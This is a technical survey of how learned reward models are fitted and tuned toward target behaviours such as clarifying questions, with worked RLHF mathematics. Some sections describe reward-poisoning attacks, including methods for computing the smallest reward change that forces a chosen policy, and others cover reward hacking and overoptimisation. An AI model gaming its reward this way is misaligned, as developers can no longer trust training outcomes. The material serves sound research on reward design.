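# Tuning learned reward models to produce a target behaviour

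## What it means to tune a reward model toward a behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does. The system being trained is called the policy, a rule that gives a probability to every action it could take or, for a language model, to every possible reply to a prompt. In each round of training, the policy acts, a reward function gives each action a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters (the numbers inside it) so that high-scoring actions become more probable. In a video game, the reward can be the game's own score. Most of what people want from a machine has no such score, and nobody knows how to write a function that computes one. In those cases the reward can come from a reward model, a learned function that takes in an action or a reply and returns a number to use as the reward.

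Tuning a reward model toward a behaviour means choosing something the trained policy should do, the target behaviour, and adjusting the reward model until training a policy on it produces that behaviour. Usually, designers instead fit the reward model to human judgements, freeze it, train a policy on it and observe how the policy behaves.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

The standard way to fit a reward model goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and Atari players without access to the true score. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. Records of these choices are called preference data. With 700 comparisons, the robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. One robot also learned to do backflips, for which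 no score existed, from 900 comparisons that took people less than an hour to make.

To get from choices to scores the team used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It makes the probability that a person prefers output A to output B depend only on the gap between their two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Here r(A) is the score that the reward model gives to A, and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, since the difference in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other. Fitting means adjusting the reward model's parameters until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. To do this, we minimise the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over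 the records.

Because only the gaps between scores matter, the data cannot determine their absolute level. Adding 100 to the score of every reply to a given prompt leaves the fit unchanged.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the recipe to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example replies, and the team first trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, and the team trained the reward model on these rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well on the reward model.

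### The KL penalty and the best policy

Maximising the score alone has an odd consequence for a language model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best policy would then put all its probability on the single highest-scoring reply. This holds even if the reward is a perfect record of what people like, and no amount of extra exploration cures it. So the usual objective contains a second term, the KL penalty:

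average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over prompts x and the policy π's replies y. The reference model π_ref is the policy before reinforcement learning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's replies. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy shifts toward replies that were improbable under the reference model. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

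This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The left side is the probability that the best policy gives to reply y on prompt x. It equals the reference model's probability for that reply, multiplied by e raised to the power of the reward divided by β, then divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of those products over all possible replies, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. It is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it cancels when two replies are compared. If one reply's reward is higher than another's by β, training multiplies the odds of the first over the second by e, about 2.7. The smaller β is, the further a given difference in reward moves the policy from the reference model.

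The absolute level of the scores isn't fixed, but this is harmless. Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions lead to the same best policy if they differ only by a term that depends only on the prompt. They also invert the formula, so one can start from a target policy and work out a reward that would produce it. The formula describes the ideal end point, though, and actual training may stop short of it.

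### Two loops

Suppose an assistant asks a clarifying question on 10% of ambiguous requests, and its designer wants it to ask on 80%. For example, a user types "Who played Annie?", which is ambiguous because the films from 1982, 1999 and 2014 each cast a different actress. The assistant usually picks one film and answers.

The two percentages are invented, but the low starting point is realistic for models of a generation or two ago. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) put 575 ambiguous questions to ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had a judge model label each response. The models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the questions. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models often caught 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. Those figures somewhat overstate their ability to detect ambiguity, since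 they also called many clear questions ambiguous. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards direct answers and so teaches models not to mention ambiguity, though they did not test this by changing a reward. Agents that use software tools now do better. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that agents changed nothing and passed an automatic test for having asked first in 56.8% of 495 runs on ambiguous tasks.

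How would one get from 10% to 80% by way of the reward model? Write φ for the reward model's parameters and r_φ for the reward model with those parameters. Write B for the behaviour measure, the test or score that decides how far a policy shows the target behaviour. The problem then has two parts, one nested in the other:

Inner loop: train a policy π_φ on the reward r_φ, with the KL penalty.

Outer loop: choose φ so that B(π_φ) is as high as possible.

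For the assistant, B could be minus the distance between the measured rate of asking and 80%. Optimising an objective that depends on the solution of another optimisation problem is called bilevel optimisation. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, describe it as a game between a leader and a follower. The leader sets the reward, the follower responds with the best policy for that reward, and the leader's objective depends only on that policy.

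"Best policy" is an idealisation here too. Training is random and stops at some point, so the same φ can yield an assistant that asks 70% of the time in one run and 85% in the next. Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, therefore define the outer objective as an average over the policies that a training algorithm returns. This average is closer to what a designer can measure, but it depends on the algorithm, so a φ tuned for one training procedure may not work for another.

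B plays no part in ordinary training on a fixed reward model. The parameters φ are fitted only to the preference data, and the rate of clarifying questions is whatever results. That rate may well be low. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to skip inputs where the task was very unclear, which presumably left the least data where a clarifying question would have been the right reply.

Refitting the reward model during training does not change its purpose, which is to predict human choices. Christiano and colleagues refitted theirs throughout training because, when they collected all comparisons at the start, the policy reached situations that the data did not cover. In Pong, for example, the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Fresh comparisons keep the reward model accurate for the policy's current behaviour. Shen and colleagues can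 also write this procedure as a two-loop problem, in which the outer objective is how well the reward model predicts preferences between samples of the trained policy's own behaviour. Tuning toward a behaviour replaces that objective with B.

### Ways of stating the target

B is easiest to define when the task has a known score. In reward shaping, the true score is hard to learn from (for example, a game may give a reward only at the end), so the designer looks for a substitute reward that trains a policy to do well on the true score. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the score on validation levels, which the policy has not trained on. A score doesn't specify how the policy should earn it, so two policies with equal scores count as equally good even if they behave very differently.

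A target policy assigns a probability to every reply, so it leaves almost nothing open on the prompts it covers. Designers rarely have one. An instruction like "Ask on 80% of ambiguous requests" does not specify which 80%, what the questions should be, what the assistant should do on the other 20%, or how it should treat clear requests.

Demonstrations are easier to obtain. An expert performs the behaviour, and the outer loop searches for a reward such that a policy trained on it matches the demonstrations. But demonstrations do not show which of their features mattered, and they do not cover situations the expert never met. They are also no use for behaviour that people can recognise but cannot perform, such as steering a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's.

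Classifiers, judge models and written rules can also define the target behaviour. A classifier that labels whether a reply asks a question leaves everything else unspecified, including whether the question is any good. A written rule such as "ask when the request has more than one plausible reading" leaves whoever applies it to decide what counts as plausible. Some rules are precise enough to avoid this. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never swear. That rule directly determines the target, which gives every reply with a swear word zero probability and keeps the other replies in their original proportions. However, a yes-or-no rule about single replies cannot express a rate such as 80%, because a rate describes many replies together.

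### Two stand-ins that can fail

Both functions in the two-loop problem are proxies, and either can be wrong. The reward model stands in for human judgement of quality, which is itself unreliable. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labellers agreed about 73% of the time, and that reward models trained on some groups of labellers predicted another group's choices with about 70% accuracy. The labellers also hadn't written the prompts, so they had to guess what the user meant. This is a problem for clarifying questions, since only the user knows which Annie they meant.

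The behaviour measure is a proxy for the behaviour. A designer who counts questions will count "Can you provide more details?", which *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, lists as a failure because it does not specify which details are missing. A judge model can rate the questions instead, as in *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), but this adds another learned scorer that makes its own errors.

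A worse flaw is that counting questions only on ambiguous requests misses unnecessary questions on clear ones. If B rises with every question asked, an assistant can get the top score by always asking, and if B peaks at 80%, it can do so by asking at random on 80% of all requests. Detecting the unnecessary questions requires a second measurement, on requests that need no question. *Task Success Is Not Enough* includes one, in which eleven models asked unnecessarily on 2.6% to 17.3% of clear tasks. A single average rate can also hide variation within a conversation. The models in *ClarifyMT-Bench* tended to ask too little as a dialogue went on and too much when the simulated user refused to elaborate.

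The two loops optimise different proxies. The inner loop pushes the policy toward whatever the reward model scores too highly, and if it runs long enough, the reward can keep rising while true quality falls (overoptimisation). The outer loop likewise pushes φ toward whatever B scores too highly. Either problem can be present when the final value of B is high, so a designer who looks only at B will not find it.

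A disappointing value of B is also ambiguous. Korbak and colleagues distinguish a badly specified target from a failure to reach a well-specified one. If the assistant ends up asking 40% of the time, the reward may be wrong, or the reward may be right and training may have stopped too early.

### Gradients or search

One of the two broad ways to run the outer loop is to follow a gradient. The designer estimates how B would change if each number in φ moved slightly, then moves φ in the direction that improves B. Because φ affects B mainly through the policy, the derivative has to pass through the inner loop, and it is then called a hypergradient. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) is an example of this approach.

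Estimating how B responds to a small change in the policy is fairly routine, but estimating how the trained policy responds to a small change in the reward is hard. Classical results assume that the inner problem is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point that moves smoothly as the reward changes. Shen and colleagues note that reinforcement learning does not have that shape. Several policies may be equally good under one reward, and a tiny change in φ can then make the best policy change abruptly, so the derivative does not exist at that point.

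The other way is to search. One proposes several settings of φ, trains a policy on each, measures B, keeps the settings that did best and varies them. Search needs only a finished policy from the inner loop, so jumps do no harm. But every candidate requires a training run, usually a full one, and yields only a single number, whereas a gradient gives a direction for every parameter at once. Search is therefore best suited to rewards with a handful of adjustable weights. For a reward model that is a neural network with millions of parameters, the case for gradients is much stronger, provided one can get them.

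## Proofs about which behaviours a reward can produce

Before tuning a reward model, a designer wants to know whether any reward produces the target behaviour, and how far the current reward is from one that does. Researchers have proved answers to both questions for small environments with known rules.

Most of the proofs concern a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, and a reward for each step. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal if no other policy collects more discounted reward on average. The reward is Markov, meaning it depends only on the current step.

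### Many rewards fit one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy and looks for rewards that would make it optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the complete set of such rewards for a finite MDP. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and number the actions so that the policy always takes action 1. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

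(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

R lists the reward of each state, P₁ and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under action 1 and action a, and I is the identity matrix. (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the discounted reward the policy collects from that state onward. So the condition requires action 1 to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

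If a reward R meets this condition, so does any positive multiple of R. A reward of zero everywhere also meets it, because every policy is then equally good. A reward that meets the condition therefore always exists, but the zero reward does not favour the target policy over any other. Ng and Russell therefore favoured rewards under which a single departure from the policy reduces expected return the most.

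Some changes to a reward cannot affect the optimal policy at all. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a family of them, now known as potential-based shaping. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step from s to s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

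If γ = 0.9 and the potential is 1 at some checkpoint and 0 everywhere else, entering the checkpoint adds a bonus of 0.9. Leaving on the next step subtracts 1, which discounting reduces to 0.9, so the visit adds nothing overall. Without the penalty for leaving, an agent could keep collecting the bonus by circling back to the checkpoint forever. The potentials cancel in this way along any path until only the starting state's is left, so every policy's total from that state changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and the policies' ranking stays the same.

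Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the MDP, any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or multiplying by a positive constant may produce an optimal policy that is suboptimal under the original reward. More changes are harmless when the environment is fixed, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) describe all of them in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

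Shaping can still help an agent learn faster. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that, for several learning algorithms, shaping produces the same updates as starting the learner with different estimates of how good each action is. In tuning, potentials can therefore change how fast a policy reaches the optimum, or what it does if training stops early, but not the optimum itself. When a language model's whole reply counts as one step, the only potential left is a term that depends on the prompt, the harmless term that Rafailov and colleagues found.

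### The smallest change that makes a policy optimal

To rule out the zero reward, one can require the target policy to beat every other policy by some margin ε. Policy teaching looks for the reward closest to the current one that achieves this:

minimise ‖R − R₀‖ subject to ρ(π_target) ≥ ρ(π) + ε for every other deterministic policy π

R₀ is the current reward, ‖R − R₀‖ measures the size of the change, and ρ is a policy's average reward per step. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state.

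Most of the theory comes from work on reward poisoning, where an attacker who wants to corrupt an agent faces the same problem as a designer. Both keep the change to the reward small, the attacker to avoid detection and the designer to preserve as much as possible of what the reward already captures.

Consider one state with two actions, whose rewards are 1.0 and 0.6. The designer wants the second reward to exceed the first by 0.1. It is now 0.4 lower, so the difference between them has to change by 0.5. Lowering only the first reward by 0.5 gives (0.5, 0.6). Lowering the first and raising the second by 0.25 each gives (0.75, 0.85). This is the closest solution in Euclidean distance, at √(0.25² + 0.25²), or about 0.354, from the original. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, use this distance, for which the closest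 reward is always unique. If one instead adds up the absolute changes, both solutions total 0.5 and neither is preferable.

The number of rival policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With ten states and three actions in each, the target has 59,048 rivals. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) proved in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* that it is enough for the target to beat the rivals that differ from it in a single state, of which this example has 20. A computer can solve the resulting problem efficiently, and a solution always exists.

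Their proof also gives a method that is sufficient, though it does not always find the smallest change. For each unwanted action, the method calculates how much average reward the target policy would gain by switching to that action in one state, adds ε, and divides by the fraction of time the switched policy spends in that state. If the result is positive, lowering the action's reward by that amount makes the switched policy's average reward ε lower than the target policy's. In the two-action case, the result is (0.4 + 0.1)/1 = 0.5, which changes the rewards from (1.0, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.6). Rarely visited states need larger changes. If the switched policy spends 1% of its time in a state, correcting the same shortfall in average reward takes a change 100 times as large.

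These guarantees require a finite environment that the designer knows exactly and in which every policy keeps visiting every state. The basic version also assumes that the agent finds the optimal policy by planning. Rakhsha and colleagues extend the method to agents that learn by trial and error, as long as the reward they lose while learning grows more slowly than the number of steps. A longer version of the paper, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), also covers discounted rewards and lets the attacker change the transition probabilities along with the rewards. Both versions treat the reward as a table whose entries can be changed independently, but raising a neural reward model's score for one reply usually changes its scores for similar replies too.

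Someone who sees only the tuned reward can partly undo the change. Banihashem and colleagues show which original rewards are possible if the attacker made the smallest change that worked. In the two-action case, these rewards have the form (0.75 + k, 0.85 − k), where k ≥ 0. An agent that follows the tuned reward always takes the second action and earns 0.6 under the true reward. An agent that takes each action half the time earns 0.8 whatever k is, and no policy earns more in the worst case.

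### The gap needed under a KL penalty

Without a KL penalty, any positive margin makes the target action optimal. With a KL penalty, the size of the margin determines how often the policy takes that action, and the previous section's formula for the best policy gives the exact relation.

Take an ambiguous request on which the assistant would ask a clarifying question with probability p after training on the current reward. Now add a bonus b to the reward of every reply that asks. By the formula, the odds of asking, p/(1 − p), then rise by a factor of exp(b/β). To reach a probability q, the bonus must be

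b = β · [log(q/(1 − q)) − log(p/(1 − p))]

The expression in square brackets is the change in log-odds. Raising the probability from 10% to 80% multiplies the odds by 36, from 1/9 to 4. The natural logarithm of 36 is about 3.58, so at β = 0.1 the required bonus is about 0.358.

The same bonus raises the odds for an assistant that starts at 1% from 1/99 to 36/99, a probability of only about 27%. That assistant would need a bonus of about 0.598 to reach 80%. With the original bonus, an assistant that starts at 30% would overshoot to 94%. A reward tuned on one starting model therefore does not produce the same rate of behaviour in another, even if the two models receive identical training. The result also depends on β. Halving β to 0.05 squares the factor of 36, and the assistant that started at 10% would ask more than 99% of the time.

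The calculation applies to one prompt at a time, not to an average over prompts. Suppose the 10% comes from asking with probability 19% on half of the ambiguous requests and 1% on the rest. The bonus of 0.358 raises these to 89% and 27%, an average of 58% instead of 80%. No finite bonus helps on prompts where the starting model never asks, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. If training stops before it reaches the ideal policy, the model will usually ask less often than calculated.

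### Correcting a biased starting model

The dependence on the starting model motivates *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In its example, a model answers a political question with a left-leaning reply 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. A user values the left-leaning reply at 1 and the neutral one at 2. Training on those values with β = 1 makes the neutral reply only 23% likely and gives the user an average satisfaction of 1.23. Training on rewards of 0 and 3 exaggerates the user's preference, but it makes the neutral reply 69% likely and raises average satisfaction to 1.69. Training on an accurate model of a user's preferences is therefore not always the best way to serve that user.

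Larger rewards would move the policy further still, but could cause overoptimisation. Wang and colleagues therefore restrict the reward to between 0 and a bound B, which limits how far the policy can move from the starting model. They ask which reward within those limits gives the user the most value on average, once the policy has responded to it.

The best reward gives the maximum, B, to every reply whose value to the user is above a threshold and 0 to every reply below it. This is because raising one reply's reward takes probability from all the others, which helps only if that reply is better than the current average. The threshold for a prompt therefore equals the average value of the resulting policy's replies. In the political example with B = 3, the threshold is 1.69, which lies between the values of the two replies.

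In practice, the team finds the threshold by sampling replies from the starting model, scoring them and solving numerically for the balance point. A different starting model generally gives a different threshold. The experiments use a smooth version of the two-level reward because, with a hard cutoff, a tiny difference in estimated value can flip a reply's reward from 0 to B.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct without retraining them, by adjusting the probability of each next word fragment during generation. In six comparisons, the shaped reward raised the average score by 0.10 to 0.32 over the same generation method with the unshaped reward. The reward model that supplied the user's values also computed these scores, so they show that the optimisation worked but not that users would agree with the scores. GPT-4, as a separate judge, rated the shaped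 method's replies at least as good as the unshaped method's about 67% of the time. This is weaker evidence than a 67% win rate because it counts ties as successes, so two equally good methods would also score above 50%.

For the clarifying-question target, let a reply's value be 1 if it asks a question and 0 if it does not. The best reward is then B for asking and 0 otherwise, and B alone sets how often the assistant asks. An assistant that starts at 10% reaches 80% when B is 0.358. The theorem maximises an average value, so B has to be chosen to give exactly 80%.

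### Behaviours that no Markov reward captures

Under its assumptions, policy teaching always succeeds when the target is a single deterministic policy. Designers often have a looser target, such as a set of acceptable policies. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some such sets, no Markov reward can make every policy in the set optimal and all others worse.

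One of their examples is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The four acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward ranks these four above all other policies.

A Markov reward scores each step separately, so it cannot make the right action in one state depend on the choice in another. For example, a designer might want an agent with two states and two actions in each to take action 1 in one state and action 2 in the other, in either arrangement. If both arrangements are optimal, then both actions must be optimal in each state. Taking action 1 in both states is then optimal too, although the designer wanted to exclude it.

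The obstacle disappears if the state contains the missing information. For example, a reward can penalise an agent for changing direction if the state includes the agent's first move. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that Abel and colleagues later resolved one of their counterexamples with a procedure for constructing states. Another of the counterexamples is less worrying because it involves a preference between two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. A language model's state normally includes the prompt and everything generated so far, so a reward can favour consistency within a reply. Consistency between separate conversations is harder to reward because neither conversation is part of the other's state.

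Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. Like policy teaching, it compares the acceptable policies only with those that differ from them by one action. They applied it to randomly chosen sets of policies in small environments. Under nearly every condition, some sets had no suitable reward, and this was more common when the acceptable policies differed widely. More sets had a suitable reward when the acceptable policies could have unequal scores, as long as each beat every unacceptable policy. A task may also have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

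These results cover finite environments and deterministic policies, and they do not address whether an agent would learn quickly from the reward. A target such as asking 80% of the time requires a randomised policy. Without a KL penalty, no reward can make 80% the unique best rate on a single request, because always asking or never asking does at least as well. A bonus of 0.358 can make it the unique best rate when the penalty is included.

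Miura (2023) proved in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that a reward made of several numbers can characterise every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions under which an ordinary reward can express goals that have multiple objectives or are sensitive to risk.

### What data cannot settle

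A designer who fits a reward model to data also needs to know how far the data determine the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect knowledge of optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. Skalse and colleagues therefore work out, for several kinds of data, which rewards would remain possible after infinitely many observations.

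Demonstrations from an optimal expert narrow down the reward the least, since they rule out only rewards that would have made the expert act differently. Demonstrations from an expert who makes mistakes narrow it down further, as long as mistakes that lose more reward are rarer in a known way. The remaining rewards then differ by potential-based shaping and by changes that leave the average reward of every action the same.

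If people comparing two outcomes always choose the better one, their choices reveal the order of the outcomes but not the size of the differences. For example, knowing that A is better than B and B is better than C does not settle whether a coin flip between A and C is better than getting B for certain. Noisy choices that follow the Bradley-Terry formula do reveal the sizes, because people make more mistakes when the difference is small. The sizes matter under a KL penalty, where doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty's coefficient β.

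Several rewards can fit the same data, and the differences between them may be harmless in one environment and serious in another. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either outcome averages 1, and so does a reward of 101 for X and −99 for Y, so demonstrations in this environment cannot distinguish the two rewards. If the probability of X rises to 60%, the first reward still averages 1 but the second averages 21. Skalse and colleagues prove that a learned reward can be essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ. This result requires that the reward can depend on the next state, and does not hold if it depends only on the current state and action.

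The theorems require infinite data and people who choose exactly as the model assumes, which real labellers do not. Even in that ideal case, the data rule out the bonus for clarifying questions. Suppose labellers have no preference between asking and answering on some request. An accurate reward model scores both replies equally and predicts that labellers choose the question 50% of the time. If the designer adds a bonus of 0.358 to the question, the prediction rises to 59%. At β = 0.1, the bonus that causes this nine-point error is also enough to raise the assistant's rate of asking from 10% to 80%.

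## Proofs about how an accurate-looking reward model can mislead

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons, which they set aside before fitting it. The standard measure is accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the output that people preferred. A reward model can be accurate on this test and still train a bad policy. Several proofs show how this happens and what would prevent it.

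### Low average error, high regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) call the problem an error-regret mismatch. The error is the gap between the learned reward and the true one, averaged over the data. Regret is how much less true reward the trained policy gets than the best available policy. The average error mostly reflects behaviour that was common in the data, but training moves the policy toward whatever behaviour gets the highest learned reward, which may have been rare.

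Suppose a harmful reply to some prompt makes up 0.1% of the data. Its true reward is 0, and the true reward of every other reply is 1. The reward model scores the other replies correctly but gives the harmful reply a reward of 1.1, so its average error is 0.0011. Without a KL penalty, the best policy for this reward model always gives the harmful reply, which is the largest regret possible. More test data from the same source would hardly help, since 1,000 replies would include about one harmful reply.

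Fluri and colleagues prove that a low enough error guarantees low regret, provided the data give some probability to every action in every state. The rarer the rarest behaviour is in the data, the lower the error must be. With one prompt and no penalty, if every reply has probability at least p in the data and the average error is ε, the regret is at most ε/p. If the rarest reply has a probability of one in a million, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 requires an average error below one in ten million. For any error that a developer could realistically reach, there are data distributions under which a reward model achieves that error but the policy trained on it has high regret. Sometimes no data distribution is safe. For example, if there are 1,000 different harmful replies, at least one must make up 0.1% of the data or less, however the developer collects it.

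A KL penalty partly fixes this. In the example, the harmful reply scores 0.1 more than the others. If its probability under the reference model is 0.1%, training with β = 0.1 multiplies its odds by e, which raises its probability to only about 0.27%. The penalty works here because the scoring error gives the harmful reply an advantage no larger than β.

A larger scoring error defeats it. For the policy to give the harmful reply half of the probability, the reward model would have to score that reply at 1.69, and its average error would still be only 0.0017. If the reply's probability before tuning were one in a million, it would need a score of 2.38, but the average error would fall to about 2.4 millionths. As the reply gets rarer, the score needed grows only logarithmically, while the reply's weight in the average shrinks in proportion to its probability, so less average error is enough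 to mislead the policy.

Fluri and colleagues prove a general version of this for language models. If every prompt has a reply that is close to the worst possible and rare enough under the reference model for a given penalty strength β, then data sampled from the reference model are unsafe at that β. Both conditions are easy to meet because there are so many possible replies. A larger β makes the second condition harder to meet, but it also keeps the policy closer to the reference model, including its flaws.

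These are worst-case results, but Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that the standard method of fitting a reward model does not always avoid the worst case. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula. With more comparisons, the standard method estimates the weights more accurately, as measured on the kinds of pairs in the data. Yet for any number of comparisons, there are problems in which the policy that picks the highest-scoring reply loses at least 0.1 in true reward on average.

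Their remedy is pessimism. The designer considers every set of weights that is plausible given the data, rather than only the best estimate, and picks the policy whose lowest plausible reward is highest. The loss then shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. This guarantee requires data that cover the behaviour of a good policy reasonably well. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) questions whether any fixed dataset does this for a language model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proves a similar guarantee, but also assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward.

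Pessimism can also be a problem for a designer who wants an unusual behaviour, because it lowers the reward for whatever the data rarely contain, which may include the target behaviour. Clarifying questions were probably rare in InstructGPT's preference data, so a pessimistic reward model would tend to discourage them.

### A three-reply example

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small worked example. A model has three possible replies to a prompt, here called good, fair and poor, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Before training, the model gives the good and fair replies 49% of the time each and the poor one 2%. The learned reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature that the poor reply has a lot of, so the good, fair and poor replies score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64.

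This learned reward ranks the poor reply above both the good and the fair one, yet it looks reliable on the model's own outputs. It correctly ranks about 92% of pairs of different replies sampled from the untrained model, because nearly all of these pairs compare the good reply with the fair one. Its correlation with true quality is 0.88.

Apart from the starting quality, the values in the table are this report's own calculations, using the KL formula for the best policy. Gans proves only that quality approaches 0.4 as β approaches zero.

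| β | Good reply | Fair reply | Poor reply | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.003 | 3% | 0% | 97% | 0.639 | 0.415 |

At first, training mainly replaces the fair reply with the good one, because the learned reward correctly scores the good reply much higher (by 0.14). It wrongly scores the poor reply above the good one, but only by 0.02. At β = 0.1, this gap multiplies the poor reply's odds relative to the good one by 1.22, which makes little difference to a reply that starts at 2%. At β = 0.003, it multiplies them by almost 800.

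Quality peaks at about 0.862, when β is near 0.035. When β is below about 0.008, the trained model is worse than the untrained one. The learned reward keeps rising as β falls, so a designer watching only the learned reward could not tell where quality peaked. A later section covers experiments with language models that measured the same rise and fall in quality.

Gans suggests keeping β larger when the reward may be wrong. This limits the damage, but at β = 0.1 it also gives up some of the possible improvement. Correcting the reward would work better. If the poor reply scored 0.61 instead of 0.64, the good reply would have the highest score, and true quality would keep rising toward 0.9 as β fell. On pairs sampled from the untrained model, this correction would raise accuracy only from 92% to 96%.

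### Why nearly every proxy is hackable

One response would be to demand a reward model for which this can never happen. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define such a reward and prove that it hardly ever exists. Write J₁(π) for the average total reward of policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) for the same under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

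J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that switching from π′ to π raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a clean attic a higher score than a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth more to the owner. A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be hackable or unhackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts clean rooms is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because cleaning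 the other two rooms scores higher than cleaning the kitchen but is worth only 2.5.

Even the safe proxies become hackable once the robot can act at random. The proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, for example, was unhackable without randomness. But a policy of cleaning only the attic, and only one time in ten, earns 0.1 on both the proxy and the true reward. A policy of always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the worse policy scores higher on the proxy.

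Skalse and colleagues prove that in every finite environment, if all randomised policies are allowed, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same total. A policy's average total reward is the sum, over states and actions, of the reward for each action times how often the policy takes it, with later steps discounted. It is therefore a linear function of those frequencies, like the height of a tilted plane. If the planes for the proxy and the true reward tilt in different directions, some step goes up on one and down on the other.

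The result for randomised policies still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic, because each of these sets contains a region in which the policy can vary slightly in every direction, which is enough for the proof. It doesn't hold if the policy must come from a finite list, because then there is always some unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and isn't constant. The result for randomised policies is more relevant to language models, because they sample their replies and training changes the probabilities of those replies gradually.

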